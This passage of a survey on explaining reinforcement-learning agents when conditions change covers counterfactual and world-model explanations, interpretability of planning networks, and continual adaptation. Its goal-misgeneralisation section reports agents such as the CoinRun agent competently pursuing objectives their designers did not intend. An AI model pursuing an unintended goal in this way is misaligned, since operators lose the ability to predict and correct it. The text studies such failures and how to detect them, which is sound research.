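They first turned each state into 132 human-readable "experiential features", such as the distance from the adversary to the goal, or whether the agent is nearer the goal than the adversary is. They then chose reaching a fuel pod, reaching the goal and getting caught as milestones. They gave each time step a strategy label, such as "going for the fuel closest to the goal", based on which milestone came next, and trained a decision tree to predict the label from the features. One of its rules was that the agent heads straight for the goal if the goal is nearer than the fuel pod closest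 to it. A second tree predicted from the starting position whether the agent would succeed.

The labels are assigned in hindsight, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge using the word "strategy" loosely. For example, a warehouse robot that skidded into the charging bay would count as having gone there to charge.

The agent had a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This let the researchers train the same kind of trees on imagined runs, in which the model supplies each next state, and compare them with trees trained on real runs. They tested all the trees on real data.

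| Tree | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, from real runs | 86.9 | 65.9 |
| Outcome, from imagined runs | 85.9 | 63.1 |
| Strategy, from real runs | 78.4 | 43.6 |
| Strategy, from imagined runs | 75.5 | 37.8 |

Imagined data did almost as well as real data, but the high accuracies come largely from common cases. Balanced accuracy gives every label equal weight, common or rare, and a tree that always predicted the same outcome would score 50 per cent on it. The outcome trees do only moderately better than that, and the strategy trees mostly miss the rarer strategies. An operator might most want to know about these strategies, because a behaviour that was rare in training can become common after a change. The experiment did not involve a change of conditions.

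*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gave people tools to look for such conditions themselves. Participants explored the behaviour of a simulated car to find the event that made it lose control. The researchers had joined two policies so that an erratic one took over when, for instance, the car was in the second lane and above another car. They meant this to mimic an agent that meets a state outside its training, though real failures may not have such a clear trigger.

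### When the imagined world is out of date

Imagined runs are attractive because producing them doesn't require a real oil spill. Acharya and colleagues propose using them to find the conditions for success before sending an agent somewhere new, and they note that the quality of the world model limits this approach. The survey *World Models* (2026) likewise states that the success of learning from imagined experience depends on whether the model captures what matters for the decision.

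Suppose the warehouse robot's world model comes from the dry weeks and predicts a slip on 1 per cent of trips up the ramp. In 1,000 imagined trips the robot slips about ten times, but after the spill it would really slip about 300 times. A tree trained on the imagined trips would therefore list the ramp among the conditions for success. The tree would also have almost no examples of what the robot does after a slip, so it could not describe that behaviour, which the spill had made important.

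The error grows along the run. The first action is usually right, because the robot chooses it in its real state. The model then predicts that the robot is still climbing, when in fact it has slid into a shelf. From there on, the imagined run shows the robot's choices in places it does not reach. An operator can therefore trust an imagined run more for the robot's next action than for its position ten steps later.

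Acharya and colleagues' agent also used its world model to choose actions. At each step, it searched several moves ahead in the model and took the first move of the best sequence it found. Even an outdated imagined run explains why such an agent acted, since it shows the predicted future on which the agent based its choice.

Comparing the model's predictions with what happens can reveal that the model is out of date. If the chance of a slip were 1 per cent per trip, two or more slips in five trips would happen about one time in a thousand, compared with nearly half the time at 30 per cent. Two slips in the first five trips would therefore be strong evidence that the model is wrong. But the robot has to slip to produce that evidence, and even at 30 per cent it could get through five trips without slipping.

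### Searching for a change that accounts for the surprise

When an agent does something unexpected, the observer may have a different model of the environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to search for the difference. In its example, a taxi drives away from its waiting passenger because it needs fuel, but the observer does not know that taxis in this environment can run out. If the explainer, a separate program, removes the fuel requirement and retrains the taxi, the taxi drives straight to the passenger. The fuel requirement is therefore a good candidate for the explanation.

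More formally, the explainer has a model M of the environment as a Markov decision process, the agent's learning algorithm, and the policy π̃ that the observer anticipates, which may cover only some states. It also has a set of transforms, each of which turns one decision process into another. One kind removes a precondition of an action, such as having fuel. Another replaces an action's several possible outcomes with the likeliest one, and another drops a feature from the state. The explainer looks for a sequence of transforms T that solves

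minimise d(M, T(M)), such that the policy learned in T(M) agrees with π̃ wherever π̃ is defined

Here d measures how much the environment has changed. In the experiments it was simply the number of changes.

The search tries small changes before large ones. If letting the taxi drive through walls does not produce the anticipated route, ignorance of the walls does not explain the surprise, and the search tries another change. Retraining makes the search slow. With 20 possible changes and up to three at a time, there are 1,350 combinations even if their order does not matter, and the basic version retrains the agent from scratch for each one. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting from the policy they already have and by testing changes in groups. If removing every wall makes no difference, they skip the individual walls. In one environment, the basic search took more than seven times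 as long as the version with both shortcuts. The faster version still matched at least 84 per cent of the anticipated actions in every single-agent environment.

The method was tested in 12 environments with simulated observers and no human participants. Each simulated observer planned with a model that lacked some feature of the environment, so each surprise had a known kind of cause. Real observers can be surprised for reasons missing from the list of transforms, and the method will then return either nothing or a change that happens to produce the right route.

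The spill shows how easily a wrong change could do so. The operator knows about the wet floor and expects the robot to take the corridor, but it takes the ramp. The robot prefers the ramp by 2 points, so any change that makes the ramp more than 2 points worse will send it down the corridor. The change could be a chance of slipping above 11 per cent, a steeper ramp that loses 3 more points for energy use, or a locked gate. Each counts as one change, so the distance measure does not show which of them has really happened.

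The robot lacks information that its operator has about the oil, whereas in the taxi example the observer lacked information that the taxi had about fuel. The search treats the two cases alike because it only finds a difference between two models of the world, so somebody has to check the floor to learn which model is out of date. The explainer must also begin from a model of the warehouse in which the robot trained. If it began from a model that already included the oil, the retrained robot would take the corridor at once, and the search would stop without explaining why the frozen robot went up the ramp.

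### Showing the world the agent expected

Retraining is unnecessary if the agent can generate a picture of a state in which it would have acted as the user expected. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses a reverse world model to produce this picture. The reverse model learns from the same experience as the agent's ordinary forward model, but it generates the previous state from a later state and the action that led there. The user names the action they wanted, the forward model predicts its result, and the reverse model works back to a state from which the agent would have taken that action. The user then compares the picture of this state with the actual scene.

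The study tested explanations under a real and unexpected change. Four agents had each learned to make coffee from odd ingredients in a small two-dimensional world whose layout never varied. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object and filmed the agent going wrong. Seventy people tried to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw the film and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw a picture of what the agent had expected alongside each snapshot.

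| What changed | Correct with the expected scene (%) | Correct without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27 | 3 |
| An essential object had moved | 86 | 33 |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62 | 27 |
| An essential object was missing | 84 | 42 |
| All four | 65 | 27 |

The difference was significant in every scenario, and people with the pictures took no longer than those without. This is much stronger evidence than the guided clips of 2021 provided, and it concerns the first question an operator would ask, "What is different today?"

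It is less clear that the reverse model was what helped people. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted each agent to one fixed layout, so the expected scene was close to a picture of that layout. An ordinary photograph of the training world might have helped just as much, but no group received one. An agent trained in thousands of layouts would have no single expected scene, so the reverse model would have to select one of many. The researchers also picked one of the four snapshots because it showed the agent leaving the best route, a moment an operator would have to find without their help.

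The study also did not check whether the agent would have taken the desired action in the generated scene. The participants' success shows that the pictures helped them find the change, but not how the agent would have acted. The comparison only works for changes that appear in the agent's input. If the camera does not register the oil, the expected and actual ramps look the same.

### Counterfactual states

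Most research on the second kind of probe has looked for counterfactual states, which resemble the present state but lead the agent to choose a different action. These methods change the state and keep the policy fixed, unlike the work of Deshmukh and colleagues, which computes counterfactual policies. One method from 2023 generates counterfactual states with a neural network, and another from the same year searches for them by acting in the environment.

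Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the task like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They sort recorded states into groups by the action the agent chose in each, and a network called a generator learns to move a state s into the group for a desired action a′. Its training has three aims. The result should look like a real state, which a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell apart from genuine ones. It should belong to the group for a′. And converting it back should restore the original, so that the generator changes no more than it has to. The last aim is a penalty on

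‖ s − G(G(s, a′), a) ‖₁

where G is the generator, a is the agent's original action and the bars stand for the sum of the differences between pixels.

The method is weakest on the second aim because, during training, a discriminator that has learned to imitate the agent's choices predicts which action each generated state would produce. The generator can therefore produce states that change the discriminator's prediction without changing what the agent does. When tested on the agents themselves in two Atari games, between 46 and 70 per cent of the generated states produced the desired action, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for an earlier method by Olson and colleagues. An operator can easily remove the failures by running the agent on each generated state before anyone sees it.

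Even imperfect counterfactuals helped people understand the agents' goals. Participants watched three Pacman agents with different rewards and had to name the object that mattered most to each. Out of three possible points, they averaged 0.8 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. But counterfactuals did not make them better at choosing which agent should play for them, whether the aim was to score more or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game, since an aggressive agent that dies early can still score more.

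A generated state may look real and yet be out of reach. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions A that leads from the present state x to a state where the agent chooses a′. They score each sequence on three properties, of which smaller values are better:

- Reachability: R = the number of actions in A
- Fidelity: F = 1 − the product of the agent's probabilities for the actions in A
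- Stochastic certainty: S = 1 − P(the agent chooses a′ after A)

The search minimises αR + βF + γS, with weights α, β and γ, and accepts only states in which the agent chooses a′. The probabilities in F come from applying a softmax to the action values. To estimate S, the program carries out the sequence ten times and counts how often the agent ends up choosing a′. This certainty matters because the world can change before the agent arrives. In the test game, for example, the agent has to shoot a dragon, and a tree may grow back and block the shot.

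"Fidelity" here is narrower than faithfulness. It measures how likely the agent would be to follow this path, so that the explanation does not rest on the agent fetching a red key when it always prefers the blue one. It also penalises length, which R already does. For example, five steps with a probability of 0.7 each give F = 0.83, although every step is the likely one.

In the dragon game, every state that RACCER found was possible and produced the desired action. GANterfactual-RL's states were possible 76 per cent of the time and produced the desired action 58 per cent of the time. RACCER gave no answer in a quarter of cases, mostly when a well-trained agent would never take the desired action. It also scored far better on its own three properties, but partly because the researchers gave the worst possible score to any generated state they could not find within 20 steps.

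The benefit to people was smaller. After exclusions, 63 participants who had seen RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's next action correctly 76 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for 58 participants who had seen GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185). When asked which agent suited a stated priority, such as low cost, the two groups were right 53 and 59 per cent of the time respectively. The difference was not significant, and both scores were close to chance. A follow-up, *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), used explanations of the form "even if this had been different, the agent would have done the same". Participants predicted correctly 75 and 78 per cent of the time with two versions of the new method, against 69 per cent with an existing one. In both studies, participants made predictions about agents in the games those agents had trained on.

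The most recent comparison uses a more realistic task. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four of these methods, and applies it to a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. An agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages, and each state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The four methods are GANterfactual-RL, the original RACCER, and two faster variants that replace RACCER's tree search with an evolutionary algorithm. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for past actions that would have led to one. The researchers explained the agent's decisions in 100 states where the choice of action mattered a great deal.

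| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States explained (%) | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Training beforehand | 14–16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | 0.0007 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Features changed (%) | 69 | 31 | 57 | 59 |
| Plausible states (%) | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Including training, the generator takes less total time than the fastest search once it has produced about 1,400 explanations. The better choice depends on how soon the operator needs the answer. An engineer reviewing yesterday's decisions can wait three minutes for a state that differs in 12 features instead of 26, but someone deciding whether to stop a robot needs an answer sooner.

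The 99 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the researchers accepted any state in which the agent's action changed. Each action combines a source, a destination and a number of bikes, giving about 250 possibilities, so a state in which the agent moves six bikes instead of seven between the same two stations would count. In the earlier dragon game, RACCER had to find a state in which the agent would take one particular action, and it succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Explaining to an operator why the agent did not send bikes to a particular station requires this harder kind of search.

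"Plausible" is also limited to meeting three rules, such as that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. The search methods pass because they only visit states that the simulator allows. If half the docks at one station broke, the simulator would still allow states with that station full, and these would pass the test too. Correcting the capacity in the simulator would fix the search methods immediately, but the generator would need new data and many more hours of training. Gajcin and colleagues did not try any such change, and they leave tests with users to later work.

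### Better decisions or better luck

A motor command or a dose of insulin can take any value in a range, so there is no short list of alternative actions to compare. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, start from a recorded stretch of behaviour and look for a similar sequence of actions that would have earned more reward. They measure the distance between the original actions aᵢ and the new ones aᵢ′ as

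D = Σᵢ |aᵢ − aᵢ′| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They then train a policy to maximise the new return minus λD, with λ setting the price of departing from the original. Because D counts relative changes, doubling a tiny dose costs as much as doubling a large one.

The main example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, for whom an agent sets an insulin dose every three minutes. In one recorded hour the reward was 12.8, and the method found doses that would have raised it to 13.7. In a variant, the doses must follow fixed rules, such as giving exactly 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. A doctor can learn from the result what would have worked better, but not why the agent chose its own doses.

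On Lunar Lander, Dong and colleagues generated ten alternatives for each test segment and counted a success if at least one earned more than the original. Their method succeeded for 81 per cent of segments, while running the agent's own policy again from the same start succeeded for 61 per cent. These repeats may have done better than the original because they left out random exploration, or by chance. The method does not hold the chance events of the original run fixed, so an operator told that an alternative "would have worked better" cannot be sure how much of the improvement comes from better actions.

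*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that two imagined futures may both look realistic and still differ in some hidden background factor, such as the wind. Any difference in outcome could then come from that factor as well as from the action. A proper counterfactual first infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, keeps them fixed, and changes only the action.

In November 2026, *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proved that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot do this on its own, however much data it has. The records never show two actions under the same disturbance. But if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, a simple correction comes close:

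outcome of the alternative ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the alternative − prediction for the action taken)

The observed outcome already contains the disturbance, and the model supplies only the difference between the actions' effects. The correction needs no retraining. The bound on its error, relative to the variance of the disturbance, shrinks with the square of the time-step length. In four simulators, the correction raised the share of variation explained by the counterfactual predictions from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. A related paper, *Look Back* (2026), replays recorded runs under the same randomness to train agents. It finds that models that do this are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the environment.

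The correction is useful to an operator because it accounts for a change that was absent from the world model's training data. Suppose the model predicts that the warehouse robot climbs at 1 metre a second at low power and 2 metres a second at high power. Today, it climbed at only 0.5 metres a second at low power. The corrected prediction for high power is 0.5 + (2 − 1) = 1.5 metres a second. This prediction is exactly right if a headwind or a dragging cable reduces any speed by half a metre a second.

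But the proof excludes disturbances that scale the command, as oil can. If the wheels lose half their grip, the robot climbs half as fast at any power. At high power it would climb at 1 metre a second, so the corrected prediction is 50 per cent too high. The correction also fails at discontinuities, such as the point where a wheel stops gripping and starts to slide. The operator cannot tell from one slow climb at low power whether a cable or the oil slowed the robot, but could find out from a second climb at a different power, if the ramp is safe enough to try it.

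## When training did not separate two objectives

An operator can use a second climb to find out whether a cable or oil slowed the warehouse robot, because the two causes would produce different speeds. A similar problem arises with the robot's objectives. If two objectives called for the same actions throughout training, the operator cannot tell from the training record which one the robot learned to pursue, and may find out only when conditions change. The bad outcome, called goal misgeneralisation, is that the agent stays competent in the new conditions but pursues an objective its designers did not intend.

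### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

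The agent picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident, so the coin had some influence. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins placed anywhere.

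Running to the end of the level fits at least two objectives, reaching the wall and moving right. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The table compares the behavior expected under each objective with what the agent did.

| Level | If it seeks the coin | If it seeks the wall | If it moves right | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
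| Coin beside the end wall, as in training | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| End wall is permeable | Depends on where the coin is | Stays at the wall | Passes through | Passed through all 114 times it got there |

Moving the coin gives evidence against the coin being the main objective, but distinguishing an agent that seeks the wall from one that simply moves right requires the permeable wall. The table also covers only the objectives somebody thought of. An agent that moves away from its starting point would behave the same way in all three rows, and to rule that out an experimenter would have to start it on the right.

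Two visual cues can coincide in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), so it was following colour more than shape. In another task, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. When this ratio was reversed, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need before it opened the last chest.

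### Why more training footage does not help

Suppose an observer initially thinks the coin is three times as likely as the wall to be the agent's objective. If both objectives predict the same behaviour in every training level, the behaviour observed in those levels is equally probable under either. The observer should therefore still think the coin three times as likely after a million levels, and only a level in which the predictions differ can change those odds.

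Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. They call a level θ non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one:

argmax V_unintended(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_intended(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return of policy π in that level. Such levels never penalise an agent for pursuing the unintended goal as well as it can.

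Training may fail to separate two goals even if a few levels distinguish them. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals. A policy that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. If α is 1 per cent, the designer would see an average return within 0.01 of the maximum and have little reason to worry.

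The outcome that the proof shows is possible also occurred in experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese they had to find was usually in the top-left corner. Under standard training, the agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, the agents stopped relying on it once the cheese was elsewhere in about 1 per cent of levels. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

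Their remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent earns. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so selecting for regret picks those levels. When such levels made up 1 per cent of the training levels in the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried produced an agent that went to the cheese. The methods were less reliable when these levels were rarer, and in a keys-and-chests task one method did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best possible return was wrong. The methods also cannot help if no available level separates the goals. These experiments tested training methods under a real shift and did not test explanations.

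### Reading preferences from the training history

An operator who knows how an agent was trained may be able to guess its objectives reasonably well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again, usually with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

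Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the choice between A and B as

P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.7 per cent of the time, so most of the preferences were orderly.

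Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the gem and the line. Brown and Young link the preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used, but the earlier agents had convolutional networks too, so the networks cannot be the whole explanation. The particular objects probably matter too. In the newer experiment, a cross was the most influential feature and the colour black the least. One agent's preference for colour or shape may therefore not carry over to another.

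Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after a second round of training that did not reward those features. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. They wrote the value of an object as

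V(φ) = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's features, w holds ten numbers that change during simulated training, and the matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. A single set of 57 fitted parameters covered 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one round of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two, and did so better than the alternatives they compared. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order. The study used one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. It did test its predictions under a real shift, which makes it a useful guide to which cues an experimenter should separate first.

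### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for an agent's objectives in its network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent that outputs a policy and an estimate of future reward, called the value function. They used attribution to divide the value estimate among the network's internal activations. Each activation's credit is its size multiplied by the estimate's average sensitivity to it as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. The credits add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when all the activations are zero. When the activations were grouped by the objects they respond to, the group for coins usually received positive credit, and the groups for enemies and buzzsaws, which kill the agent, usually received negative credit.

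To check this, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove the signal they had linked to buzzsaws. Multiplying by the matrix I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², where v is the signal's direction among the activations, removes the signal and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The agent then lost 12.76 per cent of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures barely changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it lost 32.20 per cent, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them.

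The credit given to coins is harder to interpret because a coin and a long wall appeared together at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the value estimate should rise by 2 per cent when the two appear. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the effect would be much the same. Positive credit for the coin therefore does not show that the agent is seeking it. When other researchers later moved the coin, this same agent ignored it, running into it only by accident.

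Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's value function on 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimated value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent still moved through it. The policy had learned to move right, even though the value function had learned to predict reward at the wall.

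A network may also have more than one objective, and which one it pursues may depend on the situation. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) took a network that had learned to find cheese in the top-right region of mazes and tested it with the cheese elsewhere. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner divided, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes divided predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the walking distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to make the network pursue it.

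Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer track the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point where the routes divided changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it had the cheese in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze.

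The control was only partial. The network was hard to steer to some places, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Even so, the experiment tested an internal explanation under a real shift and identified a cause of the behaviour that no one could have located by watching the agent.

### Agents that plan

More recent work has examined the internals of agents that plan ahead. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless move may be impossible to undo. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the network's activations to predict, for each square, where the agent would later move or push a box. The predictions formed connected routes, which the network revised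 before acting.

To test whether these plans guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each offering a short and a long route, for the agent in one set and for a box in the other. In both sets, they altered the activations to favour the long route. When they altered the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time in the first set and 80.6 per cent in the second. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also show examples of readable plans in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear, but they report no success rate for these.

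In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a related network had a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how such a network builds its plan. It extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers used this knowledge to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend paths.

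Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations representing the agent's paths do not include the penalty of 0.1 points that the agent received for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. "It took the short route to save time" would therefore predict most of the agent's choices but misdescribe how it made them. The network's separate value estimate may still reflect the penalty, since the researchers think it probably counts the squares on the planned path.

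### What a reward component can hide

This matters for reward decomposition, which starts from the designer's list of objectives. Each component is named after the reward that trained its estimate, but the estimate may depend on any cue that accompanied that reward in training. CoinRun has only one reward, so the agent's value function is in effect a component value for the coin. A chart of component values would have shown a tall bar labelled "coin" at the end wall even with no coin there.

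Suppose every fragile load in the warehouse robot's training came in an orange crate. The robot also receives a "fragile" flag from the warehouse database, but it learned to respond to the colour. When it carries glass in an orange crate down the corridor, its bars show it giving up 4 points on time and energy to gain 6 on collisions, cargo damage and noise. The operator sees a sensible trade of speed for safety. Then a supplier sends steel bolts in orange crates and glass in grey ones. The robot takes the bolts down the corridor, with the same bars as before, and drives the glass up the ramp. As with the dark patches on the ramp, the bars do not show that colour is the cause.

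If the robot chooses actions by their total value, its bars at least show the estimates behind the choice. But if its policy is a separate output, as in CoinRun, the policy may depend on a different cue than the values do. In that case, even bars that forecast cargo damage perfectly would not show that the robot had learned to avoid damage.

Interventions can expose this problem, and reward decomposition can help. The operator could feed the robot recorded inputs with the crate recoloured and the flag unchanged, then with the flag changed and the original colour restored. If the bar for cargo damage changes with the colour, it helps show what the estimate depends on. However, somebody has to suspect the colour first. Changing one cue at a time can also miss an objective that depends on context, like the maze network's pursuit of nearby cheese. Testing ten cues with two settings each takes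 only ten single changes, but there are 1,024 combinations.

Searching inside the network could turn up cues that nobody suspected, but the evidence so far comes from small networks in simple games. Mini and colleagues studied a maze network with 3.5 million parameters and found its cheese channels by looking through 128 channels. Hilton and colleagues also found that variety in training affects how readable a network is. When they trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels, two researchers judged on average 84 per cent of the features they examined interpretable, against 20 per cent when they trained on 100 levels. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis about variety "highly unproven". If it holds, networks may be hardest to read where training varied least, which is also where training is most likely to have left two objectives unseparated.

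## Agents that go on learning after the change

Engineers can spend weeks searching a network for the cue it learned to follow, provided the network stays the same while they look. An agent that learns while in use keeps changing, so each explanation of it should include the date of the version it describes.

Suppose the warehouse robot has used the corridor for three days since the spill, and this morning it goes up the ramp. The floor may have dried, which changes the camera image. Or the floor may look the same, but the robot's value estimates have changed. Or the robot may be exploring. Many learning agents follow an ε-greedy rule: they take a random action with probability ε and otherwise take the action they value most. With ε at 0.1 and two routes, the robot takes the route it values less on one trip in 20, on average. Its action values do not explain that choice, and a chart of reward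 components would only show why it values the corridor more, even though it took the ramp.

An operator can separate these causes if the robot stores, for each action, its input, a copy of its policy and whether the choice was random. If the choice was not random, the operator can feed this morning's input to yesterday's policy. If that policy also takes the ramp, the new input is responsible. If it takes the corridor, learning has changed the robot's response.

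### One cycle of adaptation

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) introduces MORPHIN, which is ordinary Q-learning with added rules for when to explore and how fast to learn. After each episode, MORPHIN applies the Page–Hinkley test, a standard way to detect a shift in a stream of numbers. The test adds up the differences between each episode's total reward and the running average, and signals a change when the sum passes a threshold.

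The alarm resets a counter e to zero, and the counter then rises by one after every episode without an alarm. It sets the exploration rate, with d as the rate of decay:

ε = ε_min + (1 − ε_min) · exp(−d · e)

When e is zero, ε is 1, so every action in the first episode after an alarm is random.

The learning rate depends on the prediction error D, the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule:

α\* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + exp(−(|D| − k)))

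With k = 5, a value the researchers used, an error of 5 puts the learning rate halfway between its ordinary value α and its maximum, and an error of 10 puts it almost at the maximum. MORPHIN never clears its table of action values, so relearning starts from the old estimates.

Each trip by the warehouse robot counts here as a single step. A slip on the ramp brings a return of −26.8 where the robot expected −7, an error of 19.8 points. At an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the ramp falls to −8.98, which is still slightly better than the corridor's −9, so the robot still prefers the ramp. At a maximum rate of 0.5, the estimate falls to −16.9 and the robot abandons the ramp at once. This is a good decision after the spill. But the robot also slips on one trip in 100 when the ramp is dry, and it would then avoid a good route until exploration corrected the estimate.

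De la Rosa and colleagues tested MORPHIN on a 9-by-9 board whose goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. After the first move, MORPHIN took 136 episodes on average to settle on a new route, while standard Q-learning took 256. After later moves, standard Q-learning failed to settle in time. The standard agent's exploration only ever declined, so the comparison does not show how much of MORPHIN's advantage comes from its adjustable learning rate rather than from exploring again. MORPHIN's table also kept high values around the earlier goal. These help if the goal moves back, but until then an explanation based on them would show a large reward that is no longer there.

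In a simulated road junction, heavier traffic triggered the change detector and MORPHIN recovered quickly. A later drop in traffic did not trigger it, because the new rewards lay within the range the agent had already seen. An operator therefore cannot assume that conditions are unchanged just because the detector has not triggered.

A display could show an operator the date of the last alarm, the exploration rate, whether the latest action was random, and the recent prediction errors. The toolkit *IxDRL* (2023) computes a prediction-error signal, "incongruity", while an agent is running, to flag situations where rewards differ from the agent's predictions. The exploration rate matters most just after an alarm. A robot with ε at 1 would choose its route at random and send half its loads up the wet ramp.

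### What makes adaptation slow

The kind of change affects how quickly an agent notices it. Balloch compared three agents: PPO, which has no world model; DreamerV2, whose world model is a neural network; and WorldCloner, whose world model is a set of readable rules.

| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Second | First | Third |
| Safe lava becomes harmful | Joint first | Joint first | Did not fully recover |
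| Harmful lava becomes safe | First | Never found the shortcut | Second |

An agent that walks through lava every day will soon find out if the lava becomes harmful, but an agent that avoids lava may never find out if the lava becomes safe.

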